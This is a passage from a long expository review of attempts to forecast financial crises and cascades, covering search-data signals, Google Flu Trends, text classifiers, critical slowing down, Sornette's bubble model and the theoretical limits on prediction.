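On average, the 98 rules beat random trading by 0.6 standard deviations, and words more closely tied to finance did better. But all the rules traded the same index over the same years, so they aren't 98 independent pieces of evidence. Preis and colleagues also judged how closely a word was tied to finance by its frequency in the *Financial Times* between 2004 and 2011, so they used coverage of the crisis to decide which words should have predicted it.

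In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) applied a version of the rule to the names of 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. The arcade game "Moon Patrol" scored higher than every word on the original list, including "debt". They still reported that other search terms could predict the prices of suitable assets. In *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014) gave a machine-learning trading system Google searches, past prices or both. It earned between 0.17 and 0.18 percent a week in all three cases, so the searches added nothing to what past prices provided.

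In *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, Zhong and Raghib (2019) reran the "debt" rule on data from 2008 to 2017 and found that it worked only from late 2008 to mid-2010. Their version, which chose new search terms every week, returned 499 percent over the whole period before trading costs, with large gains from short sales during four market downturns. This is the strongest result in favour of search data. But the method relied on a Google service whose data end in March 2017, so nobody can check whether it would have kept working.

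### Google Flu Trends

Flu is a fairer test of online signals than a financial crisis, because it returns every year and doctors report the cases. In 2008 Google engineers compared 50 million common searches with weekly figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and built a model, Google Flu Trends, from the 45 searches that matched best. The review *Social media* gives the model's initial accuracy as 97 percent. The model produced its estimates about a week before the CDC could.

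Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from search queries, but its engineers had only 1,152 data points to match, and some searches fitted them by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball tracked the flu because both peak in winter. The engineers removed those searches by hand, but the model still responded partly to winter rather than to flu, and it missed the swine flu pandemic that broke out in the spring of 2009.

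Google revised the model that year. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and in early 2013 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) found in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* that Google had also placed that winter's peak three weeks late. The estimates came within 10 percent of the CDC's figure in only two of the 29 weeks between 2010 and 2013 when flu was above its seasonal baseline. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

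News coverage was one likely cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates, because it led healthy people to search for information about the flu. Google had also changed its search page to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed "fever" or "cough", which probably increased the searches that the model counted as signs of flu. Critics showed in 2014 that a projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Google's estimate for the current week.

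In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) defend using search data to track flu. The CDC's first figures are incomplete because some doctors report late, so Kandula and Shaman compared Google's accuracy with that of those first figures, rather than assuming that officials had complete data immediately. Even excluding the bad winter of 2012–13, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times as large. But when they corrected Google's estimate each week with recent official data, its error fell below that of the CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates improved flu forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions.

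This correction depends on regular, reliable data to check predictions against. The CDC publishes such data every week, but a country may go decades between banking crises, so a crisis signal could drift for years before anyone noticed.

### Too many words, too few crises

If each phrase is searched unusually often in one month out of five, then by chance alone about 16,000 of Google's 50 million phrases would have been searched unusually often before all of the last five crises. Each further crisis would eliminate four fifths of the remaining phrases, so it would take eleven crises in total to get down to about one, and no country has had that many since people began using search engines.

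Pooling data from many countries would provide more crises to study, but people search in different languages, and their habits change as platforms do. Bollen and colleagues note that Twitter's users in 2008 were mostly English-speaking Americans. The service later grew far beyond that group.

Many searches and posts are also reactions to the news. When newspapers report that a bank is in trouble, people look it up, so searches can rise steeply without adding any new information. Preis told Science News that a search signal could also become useless or be manipulated once many people knew about it.

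### Crisis indicators from reports and news

Official reports are less erratic than tweets and are written to describe the economy. In 2023 a team that included Federal Reserve economists used the OECD's twice-yearly reports on 24 countries to train machine-learning models to tell whether a country was currently in a crisis. The team trained the models on reports published between 1981 and 2004 and tested them on 2005 to 2012. The models had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.80 for a model based on share-price volatility. When set to catch 55 percent of crisis periods, they raised false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of calm periods.

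The score slightly overstates the models' skill. The list of crises came from two economists who had read the same OECD reports and graded the distress described in them, so the models may have learned to reproduce their judgments. The test period also contained essentially one crisis, the global financial crisis. When the team used Reuters news and a different list of banking crises covering more countries, the text models scored only 0.62, while the volatility model scored about 0.80.

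The models were much worse at forecasting. A year ahead, those using OECD text had an AUROC of barely 0.50. Reuters articles lost less of their predictive power, perhaps because journalists write more about what might happen next, or because alarming news can help cause a run. Two years ahead, the credit-to-GDP ratio predicted the start of a crisis better than the OECD text did.

### Hindsight in language models

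To keep hindsight out of its test, the 2023 team limited its models to 881 terms that were already common in OECD reports before 1981. The models therefore could not use a phrase like "mortgage-backed securities" to identify the 2008 crisis.

Large language models can capture the meaning of a report far better than a count of 881 terms can, but their training text includes thousands of accounts of how the 2008 crisis ended. If a researcher gives such a model newspapers from the summer of 2007 and asks how likely a crisis is, a correct answer may come from its memory of those accounts rather than from the newspapers.

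A language model tested on past events may already have learned the outcomes from its training data. When Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa (2024) gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from autumn 2019 and asked what risks lay ahead, its answers mentioned the pandemic. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu (2025) found that models could recall exact past values of economic indicators. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not solve the problem, and neither did removing names, because the models were good at inferring them from small clues.

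The safest remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only text written before it. Songrun He and colleagues (2025) did this and used the models to predict the next day's share prices from news. The models did about as well as a much larger ordinary one, which suggests that hindsight had given the ordinary model little advantage. That result may not carry over to crises. A model is more likely to remember the crash of 2008 than what one company's shares did after a routine headline, because few economic events have been written about as much as the crash.

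### Detecting a failure that has already begun

Online traces are far more useful for detecting a failure that has started than for predicting one. Suppose a bank's customers normally post about 20 complaints in five minutes, and suddenly post 2,000. No ordinary fluctuation is that large, so a simple alarm can go off within minutes. The alarm needs no record of past crises, because data from a few quiet weeks is enough to establish what is normal.

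Warnings from search queries, news and social media can come hours before official announcements. In Google's London outage, customers saw their services stop hours before the company mentioned a power failure. Tweets about Silicon Valley Bank jumped on the morning of its run, when the central bank still had a few hours to prepare a loan.

Supervisors can't tell what caused a burst of complaints from the complaints alone, however. When a mobile network fails, people also complain that their bank's app has stopped working, and a few hundred fake accounts could imitate the start of a run. Supervisors would have to check the bank's payments before acting, since a public response to a false rumour might frighten depositors into a real run.

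## Statistical signs of an approaching tipping point

Crises are too rare for anyone to learn what search queries or news reports look like shortly before one. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with a theory of how systems behave as they approach a tipping point, a threshold where a small change in conditions pushes a system into a different state. A clear lake that receives slightly more fertiliser each year may stay clear for decades and then turn murky within a season. If lakes, climates and markets behave in the same way before they tip, a forecaster could recognise the signs without data on many past crises.

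### Critical slowing down

Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down and often explain it with a ball in a bowl. As conditions worsen, the bowl becomes shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. When the bowl is flat, the ball rolls away. Marten Scheffer and colleagues made the idea widely known in a 2009 review in *Nature*, which listed financial markets among the systems that might show such signs.

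The simplest model of this is

*x*(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*−1) + noise

where *x* is the distance from the normal state and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If *a* is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 1.25 after three steps. If *a* is 0.9, 7.3 of it is still there. At the tipping point *a* reaches 1, and disturbances no longer fade.

Slower recovery makes the system fluctuate more, because new disturbances arrive before old ones have gone. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the variance *V* of *x* has to satisfy *V* = *a*²*V* + σ², so

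*V* = σ²/(1 − *a*²)

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the variance from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², about fourfold, even though the disturbances are no larger. The correlation between *x* and its previous value equals *a* in this model, so it rises too.

But variance can also rise because the disturbances get larger. If they double in size while *a* stays at 0.5, the variance also goes up fourfold. Rising variance is therefore weak evidence of a tipping point unless the correlation rises too.

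Researchers remove the slow trend from a data series, calculate the variance and the correlation between successive values in a moving window, and check whether they increase. They usually measure how consistently they do with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of dates. If the later value is higher in 80 percent of pairs and lower in 20 percent, τ is 0.6. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising correlation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

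### Stock-market crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For the more recent crashes, they also studied two other American indices, a German one and a British one. They used only data up to the market's peak, which came at least a month before each crash. Correlation from one day to the next rose weakly or not at all, but variance rose before every crash.

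According to the equation, this combination means that the disturbances grew while *a* stayed the same. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the markets were not close to a tipping point. In their model, a market has a high state and a low state, and ever larger random shocks eventually push it from one to the other, even though its tendency to return after a small shock has not weakened.

Rising variance seems to be an unreliable warning of crashes. Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of Dow data for very strong upward trends in variance, with τ above 0.9, and found 16. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and the other seven were false alarms. The count of nine is generous, since one trend ended more than two years before the crash of 1929 and another preceded a crisis in Israel. The trend before the crash of 2000 began in December 1995, and the Dow never fell back to that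 month's level, even in 2009, so an investor who sold on this warning would have done worse than one who held through both crashes.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, looked for warning signals before four crises, using six data series, three indicators and two window lengths. Each 100-day window shares 99 days with the next, so the indicators change smoothly and show long rises and falls even in random data. When the researchers ignored this overlap, nearly every trend looked statistically significant, including many in the wrong direction. They then built 1,000 artificial price histories from randomly drawn daily returns and counted how often an equally strong trend appeared by chance.

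Only two of the 36 tests passed at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce. One was the rise in correlation before the American crash of October 1987, which disappeared when they used a longer window. The other came from the way their software sorted the data into bins, and disappeared when they corrected for that. They did not confirm the strong rise in variance either, but they used shorter windows than Guttal and colleagues, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

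Diks and colleagues suggest several reasons why markets may differ from lakes. In a well-functioning market, today's price is roughly yesterday's price plus a surprise, so *a* is close to 1 even in calm times and has little room to rise. Traders also react to warnings, and a believable one might set off the crash early.

Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues found several signs of slowing down in Polish, German and American share indices (*Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets*, 2014). But they studied a single worldwide bubble, which they already knew had burst. Nayar and Islam looked at every fall of 20 percent or more in S&P 500 stocks between 2019 and 2024 and found no trend in correlation beforehand (*Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions*, 2024). They work for a company and favour their own theory, though their data agree with the two larger studies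 on this point.

### Seven cascades in cryptocurrency futures

In a market with heavy borrowing, strain might appear in traders' positions or the flow of orders before it appears in prices. Cryptocurrency exchanges publish data on both, so Garcia Seuma looked for slowing down in five kinds of data before seven cascades of forced selling in Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. The last was the cascade of 10 October 2025, described earlier. Because the results depend on the choice of windows, Garcia Seuma repeated each test with 39 combinations of settings.

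The October cascade seemed to support the idea, because signs appeared in the data on positions and orders but were almost absent from the price. In the August 2024 cascade, the pattern was nearly reversed.

| Data | Settings with a significant rise in correlation, August 2024 (of 39) | October 2025 (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 28 | 4 |
| Total value of open contracts | 3 | 23 |
| Bets on a rise versus a fall, all accounts | 4 | 21 |
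| Bets on a rise versus a fall, largest traders | 17 | 16 |
| Buying versus selling by traders who accept the current price | 1 | 29 |

None of the five showed the sign in all seven cascades. The price did best, with a rise in correlation in 67 to 85 percent of settings before five of the cascades. The two exceptions, in February and October 2025, both began with sudden news about tariffs. Garcia Seuma argues that the other five developed over hours or days, as an insolvency or a shortage of funding became known, whereas the tariff news changed prices within minutes and left no gradual approach to measure.

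This is plausible, but Garcia Seuma formed the idea after seeing the results, and it rests on two exceptions. Garcia Seuma also did not compare the price signal with ordinary periods, so we do not know how often Bitcoin's price shows the same trend when no cascade follows.

Garcia Seuma found that the variance of the balance between buying and selling fell before all six cascades for which data existed, apparently because trading had become persistently one-sided. Critical slowing down would have raised the variance. At 300 ordinary moments chosen for comparison, the variance was as likely to rise as to fall, so the pattern is probably real.

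The signal is too weak to warn of a single event. Only four of the six falls were steeper than 95 percent of those at ordinary moments. A trader who checked once a day and set an alarm at that level would catch about two thirds of cascades, but would also get about 18 false alarms a year. There were seven cascades, or about two a year.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Looking for warning signs in past collapses risks an error that *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated with a simulated animal population. The population normally returns to its usual size after a disturbance, but it dies out if it falls below a threshold. Boettiger and Hastings kept the birth and death rules constant, so no tipping point was approaching, and ran the simulation many times. In 266 runs, the population fell below the threshold by chance alone.

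Variance and correlation were calculated for the period before each simulated collapse, as a historian would do when studying past disasters. Strong upward trends were more common in these runs than in the simulations as a whole, although the same rules governed all of them.

A stable population tends to drift back to its normal size, so it can reach the threshold by chance only through a quick series of losses. During that series, each value is close to the one before it and far from the average, which raises both indicators. A researcher who saw only the collapses would conclude that the indicators had detected a dangerous change in conditions, when conditions had not changed.

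Boettiger and Hastings named the error after a mistake in criminal trials. A California court convicted a man in the 1960s after a mathematician testified that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the description of the culprit. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Several innocent people in a region of millions may fit a description, so a rare match doesn't prove guilt. Similarly, a trend that is rare in stable systems may be common among the few stable systems that happened to collapse.

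The error makes warning signs look more reliable than they are, so it can't explain why Guttal and Diks found so little slowing down, but it is a good reason to doubt positive results from a single crash.

Warning signs can be tested by comparing systems that collapsed with similar ones that survived. This is hard to do with national banking systems but easier with beehives, because there are many of them. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, first showed with models that a bee colony can approach a tipping point at which slowing down should occur. They then analysed temperature records from real hives. The expected trends appeared, but they hardly distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still not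 a good one.

Their simulations suggest one reason is that detecting slowing down reliably takes longer records, with more frequent measurements, than beekeepers usually have. A hive still suits the theory much better than a market, where a published forecast can change people's behaviour.

### Sornette's model of bubbles

Didier Sornette, a physicist who headed the Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich, thinks economists gave up on prediction too early. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) compares the forecaster to a doctor, who can recognise that a patient is in danger without predicting the day they will fall ill. On this view, crashes are the end of a process in which rising prices attract buyers who copy one another, pushing prices up even faster.

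Sornette writes that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all followed accelerating growth, often with stable or falling volatility. Guttal and colleagues found rising variance before the same four crashes, but they measured how far an index deviated from its trend. Volatility usually means the variation of daily returns, which they found did not always rise, so both accounts may be right.

Growth of this kind cannot last. Suppose a price takes eight months to double, then four months to double again, then two, then one. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 16 months of the start. Something has to change by then, and Sornette's model tries to estimate the date. Its formula for the price *P* at time *t* is

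ln *P* = *A* + *B*|*t* − *t*꜀|^α + *C*|*t* − *t*꜀|^α cos(ω ln|*t* − *t*꜀| + φ)

where *t*꜀ is the most likely end of the bubble. When *B* is negative and α is between 0 and 1, the second term describes growth that keeps accelerating until *t*꜀. The third term adds waves that come faster and faster as *t*꜀ approaches. If ω is about 9, for example, the waves might peak 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the end. Because the waves are regular on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining, Sornette's group calls this the log-periodic power law model. The bubble may end in a crash or simply level off.

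The main criticism is that the formula is too flexible. Nayar and Islam point out that its seven adjustable numbers make it prone to overfitting, that it raises many false alarms, and that some researchers have found its pattern in random data. Sornette's group also scans thousands of price series every week. If only 1 percent of random series fitted the formula well, a scan of 5,000 would produce about 50 apparent bubbles.

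Sornette's group responded to such doubts by testing its forecasts in public. In November 2009, as described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), the group began to write forecasts, keep them secret, and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Six months later the group released the files, so anyone could check that the forecasts were the original ones. It promised to report every forecast, good or bad.

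The first round named four assets. Sornette and colleagues judged that the Brazilian share index and gold had left their bubbles within the forecast dates. An index of European corporate bonds had done so just before the forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear. The second round, by Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), named seven assets and gave dates for four. They forecast that the Nasdaq share index's bubble would most likely end between 5 July and 12 August 2010.

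In the third and largest round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles on 11 November 2010 and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. They later scored their own forecasts 1, 0 or −1, using a method they called "somewhat subjective". They gave a 1 to 24 of the 27 bubbles and at least 15 of the 25 end dates, and a −1 to three end dates.

These scores are hard to interpret. The group named its measures in advance, such as the largest price fall after the forecast, but not how large a fall would count as success. The forecasts were not independent either. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day in the group's data, so one bad week across world markets could account for many of the successes. The group also did not compare its dates with dates chosen at random.

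Cotton shows how hard it is to decide when a bubble has ended. It appeared in all three rounds, so anyone who acted on the first warning would have sold about a year too early. In the third round, the group forecast an end around 12 November 2010 and gave itself the top score. The price dropped sharply at about that time, but it recovered and reached a record in March 2011.

Sornette also cites successes outside the experiment. The group posted a warning about American house prices in June 2005, a year before they peaked. It also reports identifying a Chinese share bubble before it burst. *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, describes that episode in detail. These warnings deserve some credit because the group made them in advance. To judge the method, we would also need to know how many bubbles it identified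 that did not burst. The experiment mostly targeted moderate corrections, because large crashes are too rare to test in a reasonable time.

### Classifiers trained on simulated tipping points

Researchers can simulate collapses when there are too few real ones. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues generated a very large number of random mathematical systems, moved some of them slowly towards a tipping point, left others alone, and trained a neural network to tell the resulting data series apart.

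The method relies on the mathematical result that very different systems follow the same few simple equations near a tipping point. A neural network trained on enough simulated systems may therefore detect an approaching tipping point in a real one. Bury and colleagues tested their network on 268 time series from models and real data in ecology, climate science, epidemiology and experiments on heat and sound. It detected approaching tipping points with fewer misses and fewer false alarms than variance and correlation, and could also indicate which type was coming.

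The training data include systems that never tip, which reduces the selection error that Boettiger and Hastings described. In 2023 Bury and colleagues applied the approach to chick heart cells whose beating rhythm was about to change. Yu Huang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to anticipate tipping that occurs because conditions change too fast, which variance and correlation may miss.

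None of the 268 series in the 2021 test came from finance, and a neural network can detect only the kinds of collapse simulated for its training. Bury's original network was trained on gradual approaches to a tipping point. If Guttal and colleagues are right that crashes come from growing shocks, or Garcia Seuma is right that some cascades come from sudden news, the pattern it was trained to detect would be absent. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, considers it an open question whether newer detection methods that work for one system will work for others.

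A neural network for predicting financial cascades would have to learn from simulated markets with leverage, margin calls and forced selling. As with models trained on simulated blackouts, a good score on simulated cascades may not carry over to real ones.

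## Why cascades resist forecasting

Simulations can supply far more cascades to learn from than history does, and better records can describe each system in more detail. Five obstacles to forecasting would remain: the number of ways failures can combine, the growth of small errors, the difficulty of some calculations, people's reactions to forecasts, and chance. More data would reduce some of them and make others worse.

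### Too many combinations

A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A computer that simulates one joint failure per second could test every pair in six days and every group of three in about five years, but every group of four would take about 1,300 years. The order of failures can matter too, and three failures can happen in six orders.

Better data make cascades harder to forecast in one respect, because they reveal more components and therefore more combinations that could fail together. A map with 2,000 components has about eight times as many groups of three as a map with 1,000.

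Helbing warns that risk analysts often underestimate such coincidences because they forget how many are possible. Suppose each of the 1,000 components is out of order on one day in 1,000, at random. Any particular three would be out on the same day about once in 2.7 million years, but at least three of the 1,000 would be out on about 29 days a year. Most of these coincidences would be harmless, and only testing could identify the harmful ones.

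Search methods save work by testing many components at once, as in the search for dangerous pairs of companies in Ecuador. If 500 companies can fail together without much damage, no pair among them can do much damage either. But that search drew its groups at random, so about 3 percent of all pairs never appeared in the same group, and only about 2 percent of possible combinations of three companies were tested together. The shortcut also fails when one failure can prevent others, as when grid operators shut down part of a network to save the rest.

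A utility can reduce the risk of cascades without a complete list of the combinations of failures that cause them. In a simulation of the North American grid, a small set of lines accounted for most of the overheating, so a utility that strengthens those lines protects itself against many combinations it has never tested. This works only for the kinds of failure included in the simulation, and Helbing notes that some of the worst disasters happened because nobody had imagined them.

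### Small errors that grow

Even a regulator with a complete list of loans has to estimate how much lenders would recover from a failed borrower. In 2016 Stefano Battiston, Robert May, Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues showed that small errors about each contract can multiply along chains of banks into a large error about the chance that the whole system fails.

*The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (Battiston, 2020) gives formulas for three banks linked in a star, a chain or a ring. In a star, one bank lends to the other two. In a chain, the first lends to the second and the second to the third. In a ring, the third also lends to the first.

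Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if its borrowers pay and a 30 percent chance if they fail. In the star, both borrowers have to fail on their own, so the chance that all three banks fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. In the chain, only the last borrower has to fail on its own, and in the ring every bank has a failed borrower. Now suppose lenders would recover slightly less than the regulator assumed, so the 30 percent should have been 35 percent.

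| | Chance that all three fail, as estimated | True chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.3% | 0.35% | 17% |
| Chain | 0.9% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Ring | 2.7% | 4.3% | 59% |

The same error has more than three times the effect in the ring that it has in the star. The figures for the ring include cases where each bank fails only because the others do.

Better data would remove this obstacle only in principle. FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), an account of the study by Battiston's research centre in Zurich, notes that complexity would not matter if everyone could anticipate the losses exactly. But recoveries depend on court cases and sales that happen after a default, so no earlier record can contain them. For Lehman Brothers, these took years. Uncertainty about how much damage a failure would do also tends to make cautious governments rescue banks, and banks that expect a rescue take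 more risk.

Errors about who owns whom can grow in a similar way. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) studies institutions that own shares in one another. Suppose two companies each own 95 percent of the other, and the first also owns assets worth 100. The outside shareholders' stakes are then worth 51.3 in the first company and 48.7 in the second. If the second company owned 94 percent of the first instead of 95, the stakes would be worth 56.1 and 43.9. A one-point error in one holding therefore moves almost 5 percent of the total value from one group of outside shareholders to the other. Few institutions own so much of each other, and Hemenway and Khanna prove that errors can be magnified this way only when ownership forms loops.

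A regulator can respond by calculating how wrong the answer might be. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017) derives upper limits on the error in the calculated payments for a given error in the recorded debts. With data on European banks, the errors were large enough to make a regulator underestimate contagion. Some conclusions hold despite such errors. Upper found that certain German banks looked dangerous however he specified his model, and Glasserman and Young's limit on network losses can be calculated without a list of loans.

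### Payments that are hard to compute

In the Eisenberg-Noe model, a computer can always find the payments between banks quickly, and under mild conditions only one set of payments is possible. Both results can fail if banks hold credit default swaps on one another. A credit default swap is a contract that pays its holder if a named borrower defaults. Some holders have lent to the borrower and want insurance. Traders call a swap naked if its holder has not lent to the borrower, and a bank with a naked swap gains when the borrower fails.

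Suppose banks G and H each owe 100 to outsiders and have assets of 60. Each also holds a swap on the other, sold by a sound insurer, that pays 2 for every 1 percent the other bank's creditors lose. If H fails, its creditors lose 40 percent, so G receives 80 and survives. But the contracts are equally consistent with G failing and H surviving, so even a complete record of them would not be enough to predict which bank fails.

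If bankruptcy destroys value, there may be no consistent set of payments. Suppose G owes 100, has 60, and has lent 45 to H. H's only asset is a swap on G that pays 5 for every 1 percent G's creditors lose. If G pays in full, the swap pays nothing and H can't repay its loan, so G has only 60 and can't pay in full. If G fails, its assets are worth less than 100 and bankruptcy destroys 10 percent of them, so its creditors lose more than 10 percent. H then receives more than 50 and repays the 45, so G has 105 and can pay in full. In practice, the outcome would depend on who acted first and what a court decided.

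Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* that even deciding whether consistent payments exist is NP-complete. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

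Checking every combination of bank failures quickly becomes impractical as the number of banks grows. Twenty banks can fail in about a million combinations, which a computer can check in moments. A hundred banks can fail in about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more bank in the same time. Other methods are much faster on many cases, but none is known to be fast on all of them.

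If bankruptcy costs nothing, consistent payments always exist, but Schuldenzucker and colleagues show that finding them even approximately is hard in a related sense, as is working out which banks default. Both problems would remain hard even if a central bank guaranteed every payment, because the difficulty comes from the swaps' dependence on the named borrower, not from doubt about whether the insurer will pay.

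Hemenway and Khanna studied a different calculation, the largest number of failures that could result if asset values fell by no more than a certain total. They found that this is NP-hard to compute, even if the regulator knows every holding and the network has no loops. A stress test only works out what would happen in a scenario that the regulator has chosen, so in some networks it might not come close to the worst case.

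More data can't remove this difficulty, because both proofs assume that the regulator already has complete information. A stronger objection to the proofs is that they show only that the worst cases are hard. Schuldenzucker and colleagues constructed theirs by arranging banks to act like a computer's logic gates, and no real banking system was designed that way.

Real systems may also lack the naked swaps that make the calculation hard. Without them, a simple method always works. Like Eisenberg and Noe's method, it starts by assuming that everyone pays in full. For 100 banks and an accuracy of one percentage point, it needs at most 10,000 rounds, which is little work for a computer. One New York insurance regulator estimated that 80 percent of swaps were naked, but the market for swaps on financial firms shrank from as much as $5 trillion in the years after 2008 to about $900 billion a decade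 later. Limiting naked swaps further would also make regulators' stress tests easier to calculate.

### People who react to the forecast

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term endogenous risk for danger that arises from how people in a system respond to one another, rather than from outside shocks. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. When the bridge moved slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought many of them into step with the sway and pushed the bridge further. An engineer who assumed that pedestrians walked independently would have thought the bridge safe, because the chance of a thousand strangers falling into step by accident is close to zero.

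Traders who sell whenever a model's risk estimate rises can each treat prices as outside their control, but if they all use similar models, their combined selling drives prices down.

A measure can also stop working once people have a reason to influence it. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities rely on them for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. Before 2008, for example, an American bank that held ordinary home loans needed capital worth 4 percent of their value. If it sold the loans into a pool and bought back top-rated securities based on them, it needed only 1.6 percent. Banks' capital ratios looked healthy partly because banks had learned to make this exchange. A warning based on bank lending could likewise lose its value if a regulator acted on it and borrowers turned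 to private credit funds.

Reactions also make it hard to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose an agency privately gives a central bank ten warnings, five of which would have been followed by a crisis. The central bank acts on all ten and prevents four of the crises. Only one crisis occurs, so the agency looks wrong nine times out of ten. Suppose another agency publishes a list of ten weak banks, two of which would have failed. Depositors read the list and withdraw their money, and seven of the banks fail. This agency appears right 70 percent of the time, although it caused five of the failures.

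More data on how people react would help, as Vespignani argued. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct if the forecaster knows how people will respond to it. Suppose 5 percent of depositors would withdraw their money anyway, and another 1 percent withdraw for every two percentage points in the published forecast. A forecast of 10 percent would then be correct, because it would cause another 5 percent to withdraw.

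Bank runs can have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 5 percent if depositors stay calm, which they do after any forecast below 20 percent, and that they all leave after any higher forecast. Forecasts of 5 percent and 100 percent would then both be correct. Because the forecaster would be choosing the outcome, they should publish the lower number or nothing. Supervisors can also warn banks privately. Predicting instability without naming a date, as Sornette recommends, doesn't avoid the problem, because depositors may run from a bank that the authorities merely call weak.

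This obstacle is smaller in physical networks because power lines don't respond to forecasts, though the people who run the networks do. In April 2025, the steps Iberian operators took to reduce power oscillations helped raise the voltage.

### Chance

Even a forecaster who knew every component and every reaction might face outcomes that depend on luck. In the branching process that Dobson used for blackouts, suppose each failure causes an average of 0.9 others, and the number varies at random. Cascades then average ten failures, but 41 percent stop after the first, and the standard deviation is 30. A forecaster who knew the 0.9 exactly would still be badly wrong about most individual cascades.

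Online posts offer the best evidence on how much chance matters, because websites record millions of cascades in which people pass on the same item. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often Twitter users would pass on a tweet, using only information from before it appeared. They used 852 million tweets with web links from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

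The best model in "Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" explained 48 percent of the variation in cascade size for tweets with complete information. The tweets' content explained less than 5 percent. How widely a user's earlier tweets had spread predicted cascade size almost as well by itself as all the data combined. This suggests that more data would add little, although there may be a better predictor that the researchers didn't have.

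Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in an artificial network of 7 million users to see how well a perfect forecaster could do. The forecaster knew who had started each cascade and exactly how contagious each item was. When all items were equally contagious, the forecaster could explain 93 percent of the variation in cascade size. When contagiousness differed by about 15 percent from item to item, the figure fell to 60 percent, probably because the more contagious items produced large cascades whose size varied widely. The figure fell again when the forecaster had slightly wrong estimates of contagiousness.

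Forecasters do better once a cascade has started. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, examined 150,572 Facebook photos with at least five reshares. After the first five reshares, they predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for their model. The speed of the early reshares predicted this best, while predictions based on the photo's content were only slightly better than guessing. The model was better at predicting whether a photo would go from 25 reshares to 50 than from 5 to 10.

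When different people posted the same photo, the cascades differed greatly in size, which suggests that luck plays a large part at the start. Each cascade's early growth still helped predict which would become the largest. It was harder to tell very large cascades apart using only their first few reshares.

Martin and colleagues call such forecasts "peeking" because they don't explain how to create a popular post. For someone trying to stop a cascade of failures, peeking is useful if there is time to act on it. Helbing likewise expected the course of a cascade to be easier to predict than its trigger.

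The percentages don't carry over to banks or power grids. A forecaster of banking crises has about 50 examples to learn from, not 150,000, and governments often step in to stop bank runs but rarely to stop a photo from spreading. Martin and colleagues expect the limits to be even lower in social systems with poorer data. Cascades in power grids might be easier to predict, because in most simulations the same outages under the same load always lead to the same cascade. Much of the uncertainty then lies in the trigger and in undetected faults.

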